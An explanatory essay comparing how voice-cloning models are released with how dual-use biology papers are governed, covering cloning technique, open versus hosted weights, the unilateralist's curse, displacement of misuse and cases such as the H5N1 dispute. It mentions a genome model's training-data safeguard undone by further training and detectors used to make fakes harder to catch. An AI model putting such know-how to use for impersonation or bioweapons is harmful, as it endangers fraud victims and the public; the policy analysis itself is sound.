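# Release Decisions for Voice-Cloning Models and the Governance of Dual-Use Biology Publications: What Reduced Misuse and What Displaced It

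## Voice cloning, dual-use biology and the controls compared

Voice cloning uses a recording of a real person to generate new speech that sounds like them. It can give people who have lost the ability to speak a version of their own voice, but it can also be used to fake a politician's speech or a relative's phone call. Life scientists have faced a similar problem for longer, since an experiment that helps a vaccine maker understand a virus may also help someone turn it into a weapon. People in both fields have at times held back new work. Developers have kept models private, and journals have weighed whether to print methods in full. The question is whether this reduces harm or whether someone else supplies what the developer or journal withheld.

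The answer depends partly on how hard the withheld thing is to make again. For voice cloning, that has become fairly easy.

### How a cloning model works

A voice-cloning model needs a text and a reference recording of the person to imitate. Software converts the recording into numbers that represent the speaker, and the model uses those numbers to generate speech for the text.

*Voxtral TTS* (2026), a technical report from the French company Mistral, describes how the company's model clones a voice. A program called a codec takes a reference recording of 3 to 30 seconds and divides it into 12.5 frames per second. It describes each frame with 37 whole numbers, known as tokens. One token captures roughly what the speaker is saying, and the other 36 capture how it sounds. The main network receives these tokens, followed by the new text, also as tokens. It then predicts the content token for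 each frame of new speech, one frame at a time, until it reaches an end marker. For each frame, a smaller network produces the 36 sound tokens by starting from random noise and refining it in eight steps. The codec then converts all the new tokens into audio.

A voice-cloning model can copy a voice from seconds of audio because it does not need to be retrained on that voice. In each training example, the model receives one clip of a speaker and the transcript of another clip, and must produce the second clip. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training on more than 5 million hours of speech, and *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes training on 6.1 million. The model learns from this much speech how human voices vary in general, so the reference recording only has to indicate which voice to produce within the range the model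 already covers.

Some systems give the model the clip itself. Others first reduce it to a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (192 in ZONOS3-Mini) that represents the voice. The clip contains more information, including rhythm and background sound, but Clark and colleagues got a closer match with the embedding, which scored 81.2 on a 100-point scale of voice similarity, compared with 69.8 for the clip.

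Longer recordings improve the cloned voice, up to a point. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) tested a Turkish system on four speakers and measured similarity of 0.56 (out of 1) from five seconds of audio and 0.64 to 0.67 from 20 to 30 seconds. With longer recordings, the speech degraded badly. A user with one to five minutes of recordings can instead train a small add-on for a single voice. Training took about two minutes of computing and raised average similarity from 0.66 to 0.77.

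Software scores do not establish whether people believe a cloned voice. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested clones of 220 speakers, made with the commercial service ElevenLabs using two recordings of each. Listeners who heard a real clip and then a clone of the same speaker took them for the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the median listener made that mistake in 11% of pairs. A separate group, asked whether each clip was real or AI-generated, identified the clones 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The listeners did not know the speakers, so the results apply more directly to a call from someone posing as a bank clerk than to one from someone posing as the listener's daughter. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan,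 Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cloned voices seem more human than real ones, an effect known from AI-generated faces, and did not find it.

### Hosted services, open weights and what lies between

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. The developer can keep the file and run the model on its own computers (a hosted service) or publish the file for anyone to download (an open-weights model). *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes the consequences of this choice. A host can identify users, monitor their requests, limit how many they make and block abusers. Nobody can monitor a copy on a private machine. The developer may later remove the weights from a download site, but people who have already downloaded them will still have their copies.

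The cost of hardware still limits who can run a private copy of a large language model, but speech models are much smaller. Clark and colleagues compressed theirs to 0.66 gigabytes, and it generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone. They published the weights and the training code.

Once weights are public, safeguards depend on whoever runs the model. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) accompanies one such release and asks practitioners to consider watermarks (signals hidden in the sound that a detector can find) and checks on the speaker's consent. A developer that hosts its own model can impose safeguards, but it may not do so. Saygili and colleagues keep their weights private and require a live reading from the speaker before they train an add-on for a voice. For a clone from a short clip, though, they rely on the user's statement that the speaker agreed, which they acknowledge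 is a gap.

Between secrecy and full publication lies a range that Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divides into six levels:

- fully closed, where outsiders have no access and may not know the system exists;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access through a simple interface such as a web page;
- access through an API, a channel by which other software can send requests to the model;
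- downloadable weights;
- fully open, with training data and code as well.

Staged release can mean admitting a few users first and more later, or offering a hosted version first and the weights afterwards. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) covers both and explains that going slowly keeps the model on the developer's computers for longer, where the developer can still change it or switch it off. The developer loses that control when the weights are published, or earlier if they leak. Solaiman recounts that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its first hosted release.

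Actual releases do not always fit one level, so any claim that a developer "withheld" a model has to specify which parts. Mistral published weights for Voxtral but, as vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603* explains, left out the encoder that converts a reference recording into tokens. The public copy therefore speaks only in preset voices, and according to Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model*, customers who want a custom voice must use Mistral's own platform. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) records that Inworld withheld its model's weights to limit misuse but released the training code, which Solaiman counts among the components that make a model easier to replicate.

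### Dual-use research and its four control points

Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Much of biology fits that definition, so policy has concentrated on dual-use research of concern, a narrower class whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025), Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University traced the American debate through the anthrax letters of 2001, after which a National Academies committee identified seven activities of concern. The debate intensified again in the early 2010s over gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Researchers had found mutations that could let H5 bird flu pass through the air between mammals, and critics feared that a full paper would give others instructions for making such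 a virus.

On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its earlier dual-use policies with one on "dangerous gain-of-function" research. To meet the definition, research must seek, achieve or run a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, changing which species it infects, or recreating an extinct agent. The research must also be capable of causing significant negative consequences for society.

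There are four points at which a government or an institution can intervene.

Under the 2026 policy, federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. These restrictions reach roughly as far as federal funding does. According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, including privately funded work, would require new legislation.

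Institutions that seek federal money for potentially dangerous laboratory projects need a review body of at least five experts. If a federally funded project may have gone beyond acceptable limits, the lead scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours.

The policy is much softer on publication, where journals "should consider" setting up review procedures. Valda Vinson of *Science* told the workshop that editors handle such papers individually, usually with outside experts, and have no good general solution. One possibility is managed access, which means publishing the main findings but giving sensitive data or tools only to vetted applicants.

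**Supply of materials.** Separate federal rules govern who may possess and transfer listed pathogens and toxins, and the 2026 policy leaves those rules in place. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen customers' requests. According to LegisTrack, a site that summarises government measures, tighter control of such purchases is among the aims of a 2025 executive order on biological research.

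Speech models can be controlled during training, at release, and through consent checks, watermarks and laws on use. These controls correspond only partly to those for biology.

| Control in biology | Nearest counterpart in speech models | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | **No counterpart** | Companies largely pay for their own training, so no grant-giver can refuse |
| Laboratory work | Training | Training requires no pathogen, secure building or permit |
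| Publication | Release | Downloaded weights work at once; a published method still requires a skilled laboratory |
| Supply of materials | Consent check | Both vet a request before filling it, but a voice recording is far easier to obtain than a pathogen |
| **No counterpart** | Watermark | None of the four biological controls marks the finished product |
| **No counterpart** among the four | Law on use | Bans on biological weapons come closest, but they lie outside research oversight |

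Oversight in biology is most detailed in the laboratory, and the comparable stage for voice cloning is training. Saygili and colleagues trained their model in about 210 chip-hours on a single type of AI chip. Generating the synthetic speech in their training set would have taken roughly 200 more at the speed they report. They could work with so few resources because another team's model, VoxCPM2, produced 90% of the training audio, so one release made the next easier. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) describes an even shorter route, in which one extra layer and a fairly brief round of training turned a general video-and-sound generator into a cloning model that matched speakers more closely than five specialised systems. A regulator who wanted to control training would have to watch many small projects, some of which would not look like voice cloning until late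 in development.

Of the controls compared here, limits on publishing biology papers and limits on releasing voice-cloning models are the most alike, but a model gives a misuser more than a paper does. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology pointed out at the workshop that biological designs on a computer become a physical danger only when someone makes them. Open voice-cloning weights are nearly a finished tool. Withholding them therefore hinders a would-be impostor more than withholding a paper hinders a would-be poisoner, but the impostor also gains more from any substitute.

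### Reduced misuse and displacement

A control reduces misuse when it lowers total harm across every service, model and laboratory that could have supplied the means. It displaces work or misuse when the activity it stops in one place continues in another, usually with fewer safeguards. A control can do both. If a service turns away a hundred fraudsters and sixty of them find another tool, misuse has fallen, but by much less than the service would infer from its own records, and those sixty may now be harder to trace.

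In January 2024, a recorded call in President Biden's voice told Democratic voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues report that a man made the audio for a $150 fee using ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. If ElevenLabs had refused him, its logs would have recorded one prevented misuse. But he might have had other ways to make the audio, so ElevenLabs could not have determined from its logs whether voters would have received the call anyway.

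Good evidence of reduced misuse would therefore come from reports by victims, banks, police or election officials, which cover harm regardless of the tool used. A fall in reported harm after the control took effect would be more persuasive if similar frauds that need no cloned voice, such as text-message scams, had not fallen too. Signs of displacement would emerge if investigators traced new fake recordings to other services or to open models, or found blocked users active elsewhere. In biology, the signs would be projects, staff or money moving to private funders or to other countries.

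A fall in recorded misuse on one service is weak evidence that a control either reduced misuse or displaced it. Users may have left or learned to avoid detection, or the company may have changed what it counts. Downloadable models are also good substitutes for hosted services. Clark and colleagues compared their downloadable model with hosted services in four languages. On clean recordings, it scored 83.1 for similarity, against 82.9 for ElevenLabs and 85.0 for Cartesia, another commercial service. The comparison slightly favors the downloadable model because the software that scored the test had also scored the model's attempts during its final training stage, but that stage added only 1.4 points on the full set of languages. Someone shut out of a hosted service therefore loses very little by switching. Since a private copy sends no logs to anyone, the hosted service would record the same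 fall whether a control ended misuse or moved all of it to open models.

Biology has a different measurement problem. Deliberate attacks with pathogens are so rare that a fall would be almost impossible to detect, so analysts have to look at research instead. Most of the research that a control stops or moves is legitimate. Gronvall warned that dangerous work blocked in the United States could still go ahead elsewhere. She also blamed obstacles to research for gaps in what scientists know about the H5N1 flu now circulating in birds and cows. A drop in funded projects could mean less risk, the same risk in another country, or less knowledge about the next pandemic. The 2026 policy might help to distinguish these outcomes, because it requires institutions with federal life-science money to report each year any potentially dangerous work they carry out with other funds. However, agencies may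 treat those reports as confidential business information, and institutions that take no federal money do not have to file them.

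## When withholding a model or a paper should reduce misuse: the theory

People usually have to decide whether to publish something before anyone has misused it, so they need a way to predict what withholding it would do. One method came out of a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI initially withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security.

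Critics of withholding also drew on computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the withheld model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that AI researchers were taking their rules from a field in which publication does unusually little damage.

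### What attackers and defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they could have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they cannot put it to use. The same is true of defenders, who also need an effective defence that is cheap enough to spread. The comparison leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress, so a paper could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

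The case for disclosure is strong for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw without the disclosure. The case is weaker for voice cloning and pathogen research, for partly different reasons.

A fraudster can already download a good voice-cloning model, so withholding another of the same quality would barely hinder him. Withholding a much better one, such as one that could hold a live conversation more convincingly, would still matter. A new result about a pathogen can be harder to replace, because very few attackers could repeat years of work by a specialist laboratory. Once a journal has published the result, though, a second paper on the same mutations adds little.

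Shevlane and Dafoe expect a publication to make the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use it but not to have produced it. The width of that zone depends on what researchers publish. An original idea mainly helps experts, code helps people with less skill, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. For a voice model that runs on a phone, the zone includes almost everyone. For a paper on making a virus more transmissible, it consists mainly of trained virologists with a laboratory who could not have made the discovery.

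Defence is difficult in both fields. Shevlane and Dafoe cite a real fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. It worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful and deeply ingrained habit that nobody can patch like software. Software that detects cloned speech would have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The developers of Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that filtering its output through a detector left articles that were harder to detect.

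Some defences against cloned voices are easier to spread than others. A bank can protect all its customers at once by no longer accepting their voices as passwords, but no central body can do the same for a grandmother who gets a call from someone who sounds like her grandson.

The value of publishing pathogen research depends heavily on whether medicine can respond. Details of a dangerous mutation may help vaccine makers, but publication does less for defenders when every attempt at a vaccine for the virus has failed. Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as an example. Publication can also alert defenders to a danger, but only if they had not already seen it. Banks have known for years that criminals can fake voices, so they learn little about the threat from the release of another voice-cloning model.

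Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. For voice cloning, their point that defences are hard to spread has held up better than the rest of their argument. A new release therefore still does little to help defenders. But withholding an ordinary model would not hinder attackers much, because they already have good ones.

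### When any of several groups can release

Withholding a model may not be enough if other developers can build and release the same thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a harmful release can happen even if every group means well. In its model, each group estimates whether a release would do more good than harm, with some random error, and releases if its estimate is positive. Since one release is enough, the outcome depends on the most optimistic group's estimate.

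Suppose that the release would in fact be harmful, and that each group has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. All *N* groups hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the probability that at least one releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 0.1, release is 41% likely with 5 groups and 88% likely with 20.

A single refusal changes these figures very little. If one of the 20 groups commits to never releasing, the probability falls from 88% to 86%. To bring it down to 10%, all 20 groups would each have to cut their own probability of releasing to about 0.5%.

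The number of groups able to build a model also tends to grow as costs fall. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train the language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 took. Speech models are smaller and cheaper, so more groups can build them.

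Unlike the groups in the formula, real developers compete for customers, which gives them a reason to release even when they have doubts, so *p* may be higher than honest error alone would make it. But they also read the same research and may make the same mistakes, and the 88% figure holds only if their errors are independent. If all 20 groups always reached the same judgement, the probability of release would be 10%.

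Researchers often justify publishing by pointing to other groups that could release similar work. Even Sam Altman, whose company had withheld its own voice-cloning model, said of impersonation technology in 2025 that "some bad actor is going to release it," according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI fraud crisis 'very soon'*. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, each of 20 groups could justify its release by pointing to the other 19. Their advice makes sense for choosing a common rule, but anyone predicting the effect of a single refusal still has to consider what the other groups will do.

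Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which groups become less willing to act alone. They could pool what they know, although they may disagree about whether to share that very information. Each could also require a larger expected benefit before acting, and raise that threshold as the number of groups grows. Or they could leave the decision to a vote or an institution.

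In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. In the early 2000s, two studies appeared that some people thought could aid weapons development, and a group of journals then agreed to screen papers for material that could be misused.

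Screening by journals works best when authors need a journal to reach their readers. At the National Academies workshop, Alex John London of Carnegie Mellon University listed other routes by which computational biology now spreads, including preprints, code repositories and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers of speech models can use the same routes without an editor's approval. National laws have a similar weakness, because a technology restricted in one country may be allowed in another that views it more favorably.

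A drawback of the principle of conformity is that dissenters are sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might not have worked well in the past, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his peers would presumably have objected. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply posted online, builds on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that scholars in earlier centuries deferred too much to authority, so the curse may have corrected a bias that is weaker today.

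The objection does limit what the formula can prove, because the formula assumes that the release is harmful. If a release would do more good than harm, having 20 groups able to release the model is an advantage, because a few overcautious ones cannot prevent it. A developer therefore has to show that a model is dangerous before the formula gives any reason to withhold it.

### A worked example of displacement

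The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a hosted service adds a control, such as a consent check, while other tools remain available without one. Suppose that 100 people try to misuse the service and that all of them would succeed without the control. The control stops 80. A share *d* of those 80 move to a tool with no controls, where 90% of them succeed. The number of misuses prevented overall is

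80 × (1 − 0.9*d*).

| Share who move (*d*) | Succeed on the original service | Succeed on the other tool | Prevented overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 18 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 36 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 65 | 15 |

The service's own records would show 80 refusals in every row.

The people who move also become harder to trace, because the service no longer has records of what they do. About 65 of the 85 successful misuses in the last row of the table are harder to trace for this reason.

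This loss can outweigh the gain. If 90% of the blocked users move, the control prevents 15 misuses but makes 65 others untraceable. Total harm rises if an untraceable misuse does at least 24% more damage than a traceable one, perhaps because the fraudster can reach more victims before anyone identifies him. If only 25% move, an untraceable misuse would have to do more than four times as much damage as a traceable one for total harm to rise. The comparison assumes that someone uses the service's records to stop offenders, since otherwise losing them does no harm.

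The value of *d* also varies from person to person and over time. A teenager planning a prank may give up at the first refusal, while an organised gang has good reason to find another tool, so the 15 prevented misuses could be among the least harmful. Switching also becomes easier as people build simple interfaces for downloadable models. Solaiman and colleagues describe how developers built easy-to-use apps on top of image generators, and people, including minors, used them to make sexual images of others without consent.

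### How far the comparison with biology holds

In biology, someone who obtains the information still has most of the work ahead. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much work remains. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

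Five of the 76 participants who could use the internet but no AI models (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The other 77 could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, and four of them (5.2%) succeeded. More than nine in ten participants failed, even though both groups had free access to written knowledge and the materials were in the room.

The trial tested beginners, though, and a paper on a dangerous pathogen is most useful to trained people, who would do far better. The barrier may also be getting lower. Participants with AI got further than the others at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and AI models have improved greatly since mid-2025. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely on a computer, where beginners with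 AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores, beginners with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. AI thus seems to help more with the knowledge a paper contains than with the manual skill needed to use it.

Most people who want to misuse a withheld paper would fail even if they could read it, because they lack the skill. Withholding it helps by keeping it from the few who have the skill but lack that particular result. Suppliers of materials give defenders another way to act, since they can refuse an order whether or not the customer has read the paper.

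AI models trained on biological data resemble voice models more closely than papers do. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) describes a genome model whose developers tried to make it safer by leaving viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. They published the model openly, and within a few weeks other scientists had trained it further on viruses of that kind. The safeguard failed because anyone with a copy of the model can change it, and safeguards on open voice weights can fail for the same reason.

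The two fields also differ in how harm is distributed. Suppose that voice fraud costs a country $100 million a year through 10,000 separate thefts, and that misuse of a pathogen has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The average yearly loss is the same, but the two need different policies. A developer can offer a voice model to a few users, see what fraud follows and tighten the rules. Staged release relies on this kind of learning, which isn't possible with pandemics because they are too rare and each one does too much damage.

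Displacement also matters more when the misuse could start a pandemic than when it is fraud. Stopping 15 frauds out of 100 is worth something even if the other 85 go ahead, but stopping 15 groups that want to start a pandemic is worth much less if another group succeeds. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, argues that evaluators of biological AI should look first for abilities that could help start a pandemic, because a transmissible disease can keep spreading after its release. The paper acknowledges that this departs from traditional biosafety practice, which focuses more on smaller and more common accidents. A voice fraud does not spread by itself, so restrictions that make sense against a pandemic could be excessive against fraud, especially when they also burden people who need a cloned voice to speak.

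The comparison is still useful because in both fields several groups can release similar work without each other's permission, so the least cautious may decide the outcome for all. Biologists have tried pauses, screening and funding rules to address this problem over about fifty years, and speech developers can learn from where work went when those controls covered only some groups. But the barriers and stakes differ too much to use the comparison to estimate how much a particular release will help a criminal, or how severe a restriction the harm justifies.

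### Delay as time to adapt

A developer who expects others to catch up may still have a good reason to delay releasing a model. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of cheap copies. She argues that during this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She thinks trying to keep a given ability from criminals indefinitely would fail because the cost of reproducing it falls so fast, but she supports modest delays that lengthen the buffer.

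Bernardi and colleagues divide such preparation into three kinds: making misuse harder or riskier to attempt, making an attempt less likely to succeed, and limiting the damage when one does. Against voice fraud, telephone companies could make it harder for callers to disguise their numbers. Banks could stop treating a voice as proof of identity, and families could agree to call back on a known number before sending money. Banks could also hold large transfers long enough to reverse them. None of these steps depends on which model the fraudster used, so they would also work against fraudsters who had switched to another model because of a control.

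Delay reduces harm only if defenders use the time. Suppose banks need 30 months to replace voice checks and a developer withholds its model for six months. If the banks start when they hear about the model, their customers are exposed for 24 months instead of 30. If the banks wait for the first thefts, their customers are still exposed for 30 months, starting six months later.

OpenAI's case for caution relied partly on such preparation. In March 2024, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* gave a small preview of Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio. A preview like this can warn defenders without giving attackers the model. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI says its voice cloning tool is too effective for public release*, the company urged banks to phase out voice authentication and called for more public education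 about AI.

However, the warning came two months after voters in New Hampshire received the fake Biden call, too late to give others much time to prepare. OpenAI had developed Voice Engine in late 2022, and a public warning then would have given banks about a year before that call. A developer can give others time to prepare only if it warns them while it is still ahead of its competitors.

Some banks were slow to act even after the warning. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025, nearly 16 months after the preview, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint (a stored pattern of a customer's voice) as authentication. He did not say how many, so most banks may have stopped by then. In September 2026, PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) still described the problem as a challenge for banks.

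Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan question how much time withholding a model gains. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that models available to the public are at most a few months behind the best ones. They consider restrictions on release brittle because these depend on a single chokepoint, which a cheaper way to train models could remove at any time. Governments also find it easier to restrict a few companies than to pay for better defences in thousands of banks, hospitals and local agencies. A government that relies on restrictions may therefore not build those defences, and the damage will be greater when the restrictions fail.

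Like Toner, they accept that giving defenders more time before a release could help, and she warns that this buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too difficult. They disagree mainly about its length, since Toner describes an ability moving from a leading computing cluster to a home computer in a couple of years. The question is largely settled for voice cloning, because good models are already public. The argument for delay is stronger for abilities that public models still lack, and for pathogen research, where a vaccine or a better outbreak-detection system can take years to build.

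## Publication decisions in biology, case by case

Since 2001, scientists, editors and governments have argued over whether to publish a small number of biological results that might help someone build a weapon. Nearly all came out in full, some after a delay of weeks or months, so there is much more evidence about what follows publication than about what follows lasting secrecy.

### The early cases and the editors' statement

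Australian researchers looking for a way to control wild mice accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared that a similar change could help smallpox get past its vaccine. In January 2001, Democracy Now! reported that the researchers had ended the project and decided to make their findings public. Australian government authorities had reviewed and approved both the experiment and its publication, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*.

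The researchers published their findings in full. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains that the government worried another group might make the same change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. A second group at the same institution argued that the result had been predictable, in which case secrecy would have kept little from an expert. Other experts credited publication with prompting work on smallpox drugs, because the result suggested that a vaccine might not be enough. If they are right, publication had a visible benefit, and the attack that critics feared has not happened.

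The experiment was about controlling mice. Journalists explained its relevance to biological weapons to a much larger audience than the paper's, so they probably did more than the paper to spread the idea. Someone who wanted to repeat the experiment would still have needed the paper.

Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reported that a group of 32 journal editors announced guidelines for papers on sensitive research on 15 February 2003. According to *Dual dual-use research of concern*, the guidelines require enough detail for other scientists to repeat an experiment. Under the guidelines, editors should also consider changing or refusing a paper when its potential harm outweighs its benefit. These aims conflict in the hardest cases, because the details that let a colleague check an experiment also let someone else copy it. The editors left each journal to resolve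 this conflict.

Journals have rarely rejected a paper over safety or security. The American Society for Microbiology later set up a committee to examine worrying submissions. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan told the 2025 National Academies workshop that the society had asked for changes but had never rejected a paper on those grounds. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* reports that journal editors have almost always published gain-of-function papers in full, usually after asking for more detail about laboratory precautions. Authors may have removed details or decided not to submit because of the guidelines, but nobody has counted those decisions.

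In 2005, scientists reconstructed the extinct 1918 influenza virus to learn why it had been so deadly. The US health department asked the new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the work. According to Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing?*, the board unanimously recommended full publication. Some scientists objected to reconstructing the virus at all, but withholding the paper would not have undone the reconstruction.

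The same year, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled how an attacker could poison the American milk supply and how to prevent it. The health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish the paper. The journal waited about four weeks, met officials, and then published it in full. Meanwhile, Wein had described the threat in *The New York Times*, where it reached far more people than usually read the journal. There is no sign that delaying publication of the calculations prevented anything.

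### The H5N1 dispute

In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had reached a similar result by a different method. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

Fouchier called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, and newspapers covered the story widely. Anyone following the news could therefore learn that the experiment was possible before the journals published it.

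On 20 December 2011 the advisory board, which had cleared the 1918 paper, announced its unanimous recommendation that the journals publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. People with a legitimate need would receive the full versions. The board had never before asked anyone to hold back part of a paper.

A month later, about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days. In February 2012, a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva reached a different conclusion from the board's. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. The group also wanted the pause extended.

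The American government then asked the board to review revised manuscripts. On 30 March 2012 the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, a little over four months after the board's first recommendation, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about six months after it.

The board changed its mind after the revised papers gave more information about how the viruses spread, and most members concluded that the work was less dangerous than it had seemed. Ken Berns, a board member, gave another reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: "they couldn't make redaction work". No international system existed for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency would run one. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* adds that one laboratory was in the Netherlands and one journal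 was international, so nobody had the authority to decide who should receive the full papers.

American policy made a compromise even harder. A 1985 presidential directive allowed the government only to classify basic research or leave it open, and classifying work already done in an open laboratory was impractical. One board member also complained that officials had chosen speakers who favored publication. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the details were safe to publish, because the board might have struggled to withhold them even if every member had still thought them dangerous.

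**The case for publishing.** Fouchier and Kawaoka argued that a similar virus could arise naturally. Lewis and colleagues note that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild strains, though not all in the same one. Health officials who knew the mutations could watch for them in birds and prepare vaccines earlier. By April 2012, about 60% of the 602 people with recorded H5N1 infections had died. The true death rate may have been lower, since mild cases are easier to miss, but even a much lower rate would be catastrophic in a pandemic.

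Others doubted that redaction would keep the details secret. Colleagues of both teams already knew the methods and results. Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, who wanted to end such research altogether, called controls at the publication stage "utterly futile". Tu points out that hundreds of scientists would have received the full papers. One of them might well have had bad intentions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had spent decades studying anthrax in government laboratories, sent the anthrax letters of 2001. He would have had a strong case for seeing new anthrax research.

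Supporters of redaction thought the scientists had created a danger in order to study it. They feared that publishing the sequences would make it much easier to build a harmful strain, and that accidents would become more likely as more laboratories worked with such viruses. Redaction could not prevent an accident in the two laboratories that already had the viruses, though it might have discouraged other laboratories from making them.

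Much of the disagreement was about what health officials could do with a list of mutations. The list could save lives if countries with infected poultry tested many birds and acted quickly. Otherwise, it would mainly help people who had a laboratory and wanted to make the virus. The board's original plan was to give the list to health officials and withhold it from most other people, but the plan needed an organisation to run it.

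**The Dutch export licence.** In April 2012 the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish. Export controls covered knowledge as well as goods, and officials refused to apply the usual exemption for basic research. If he published without a licence, he faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He first said he would do so, then applied for a licence and received it within days.

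A Dutch court ruled in September 2013 that the government had been entitled to demand the licence. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 because Fouchier's institution had already obtained the licence, which left the legal question open. Dutch law could have held back only one of the two papers, because Kawaoka's came from Wisconsin. Readers could still have learned from Kawaoka's paper that bird flu could be made to spread between mammals.

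**The researchers' pause** lasted about a year, until January 2013. It had a clearer effect than the attempt at redaction, because laboratories that wanted to do this work waited. Few laboratories had the skill and equipment for it (*N* was small in the formula for unilateral release), so a voluntary agreement could cover most of them.

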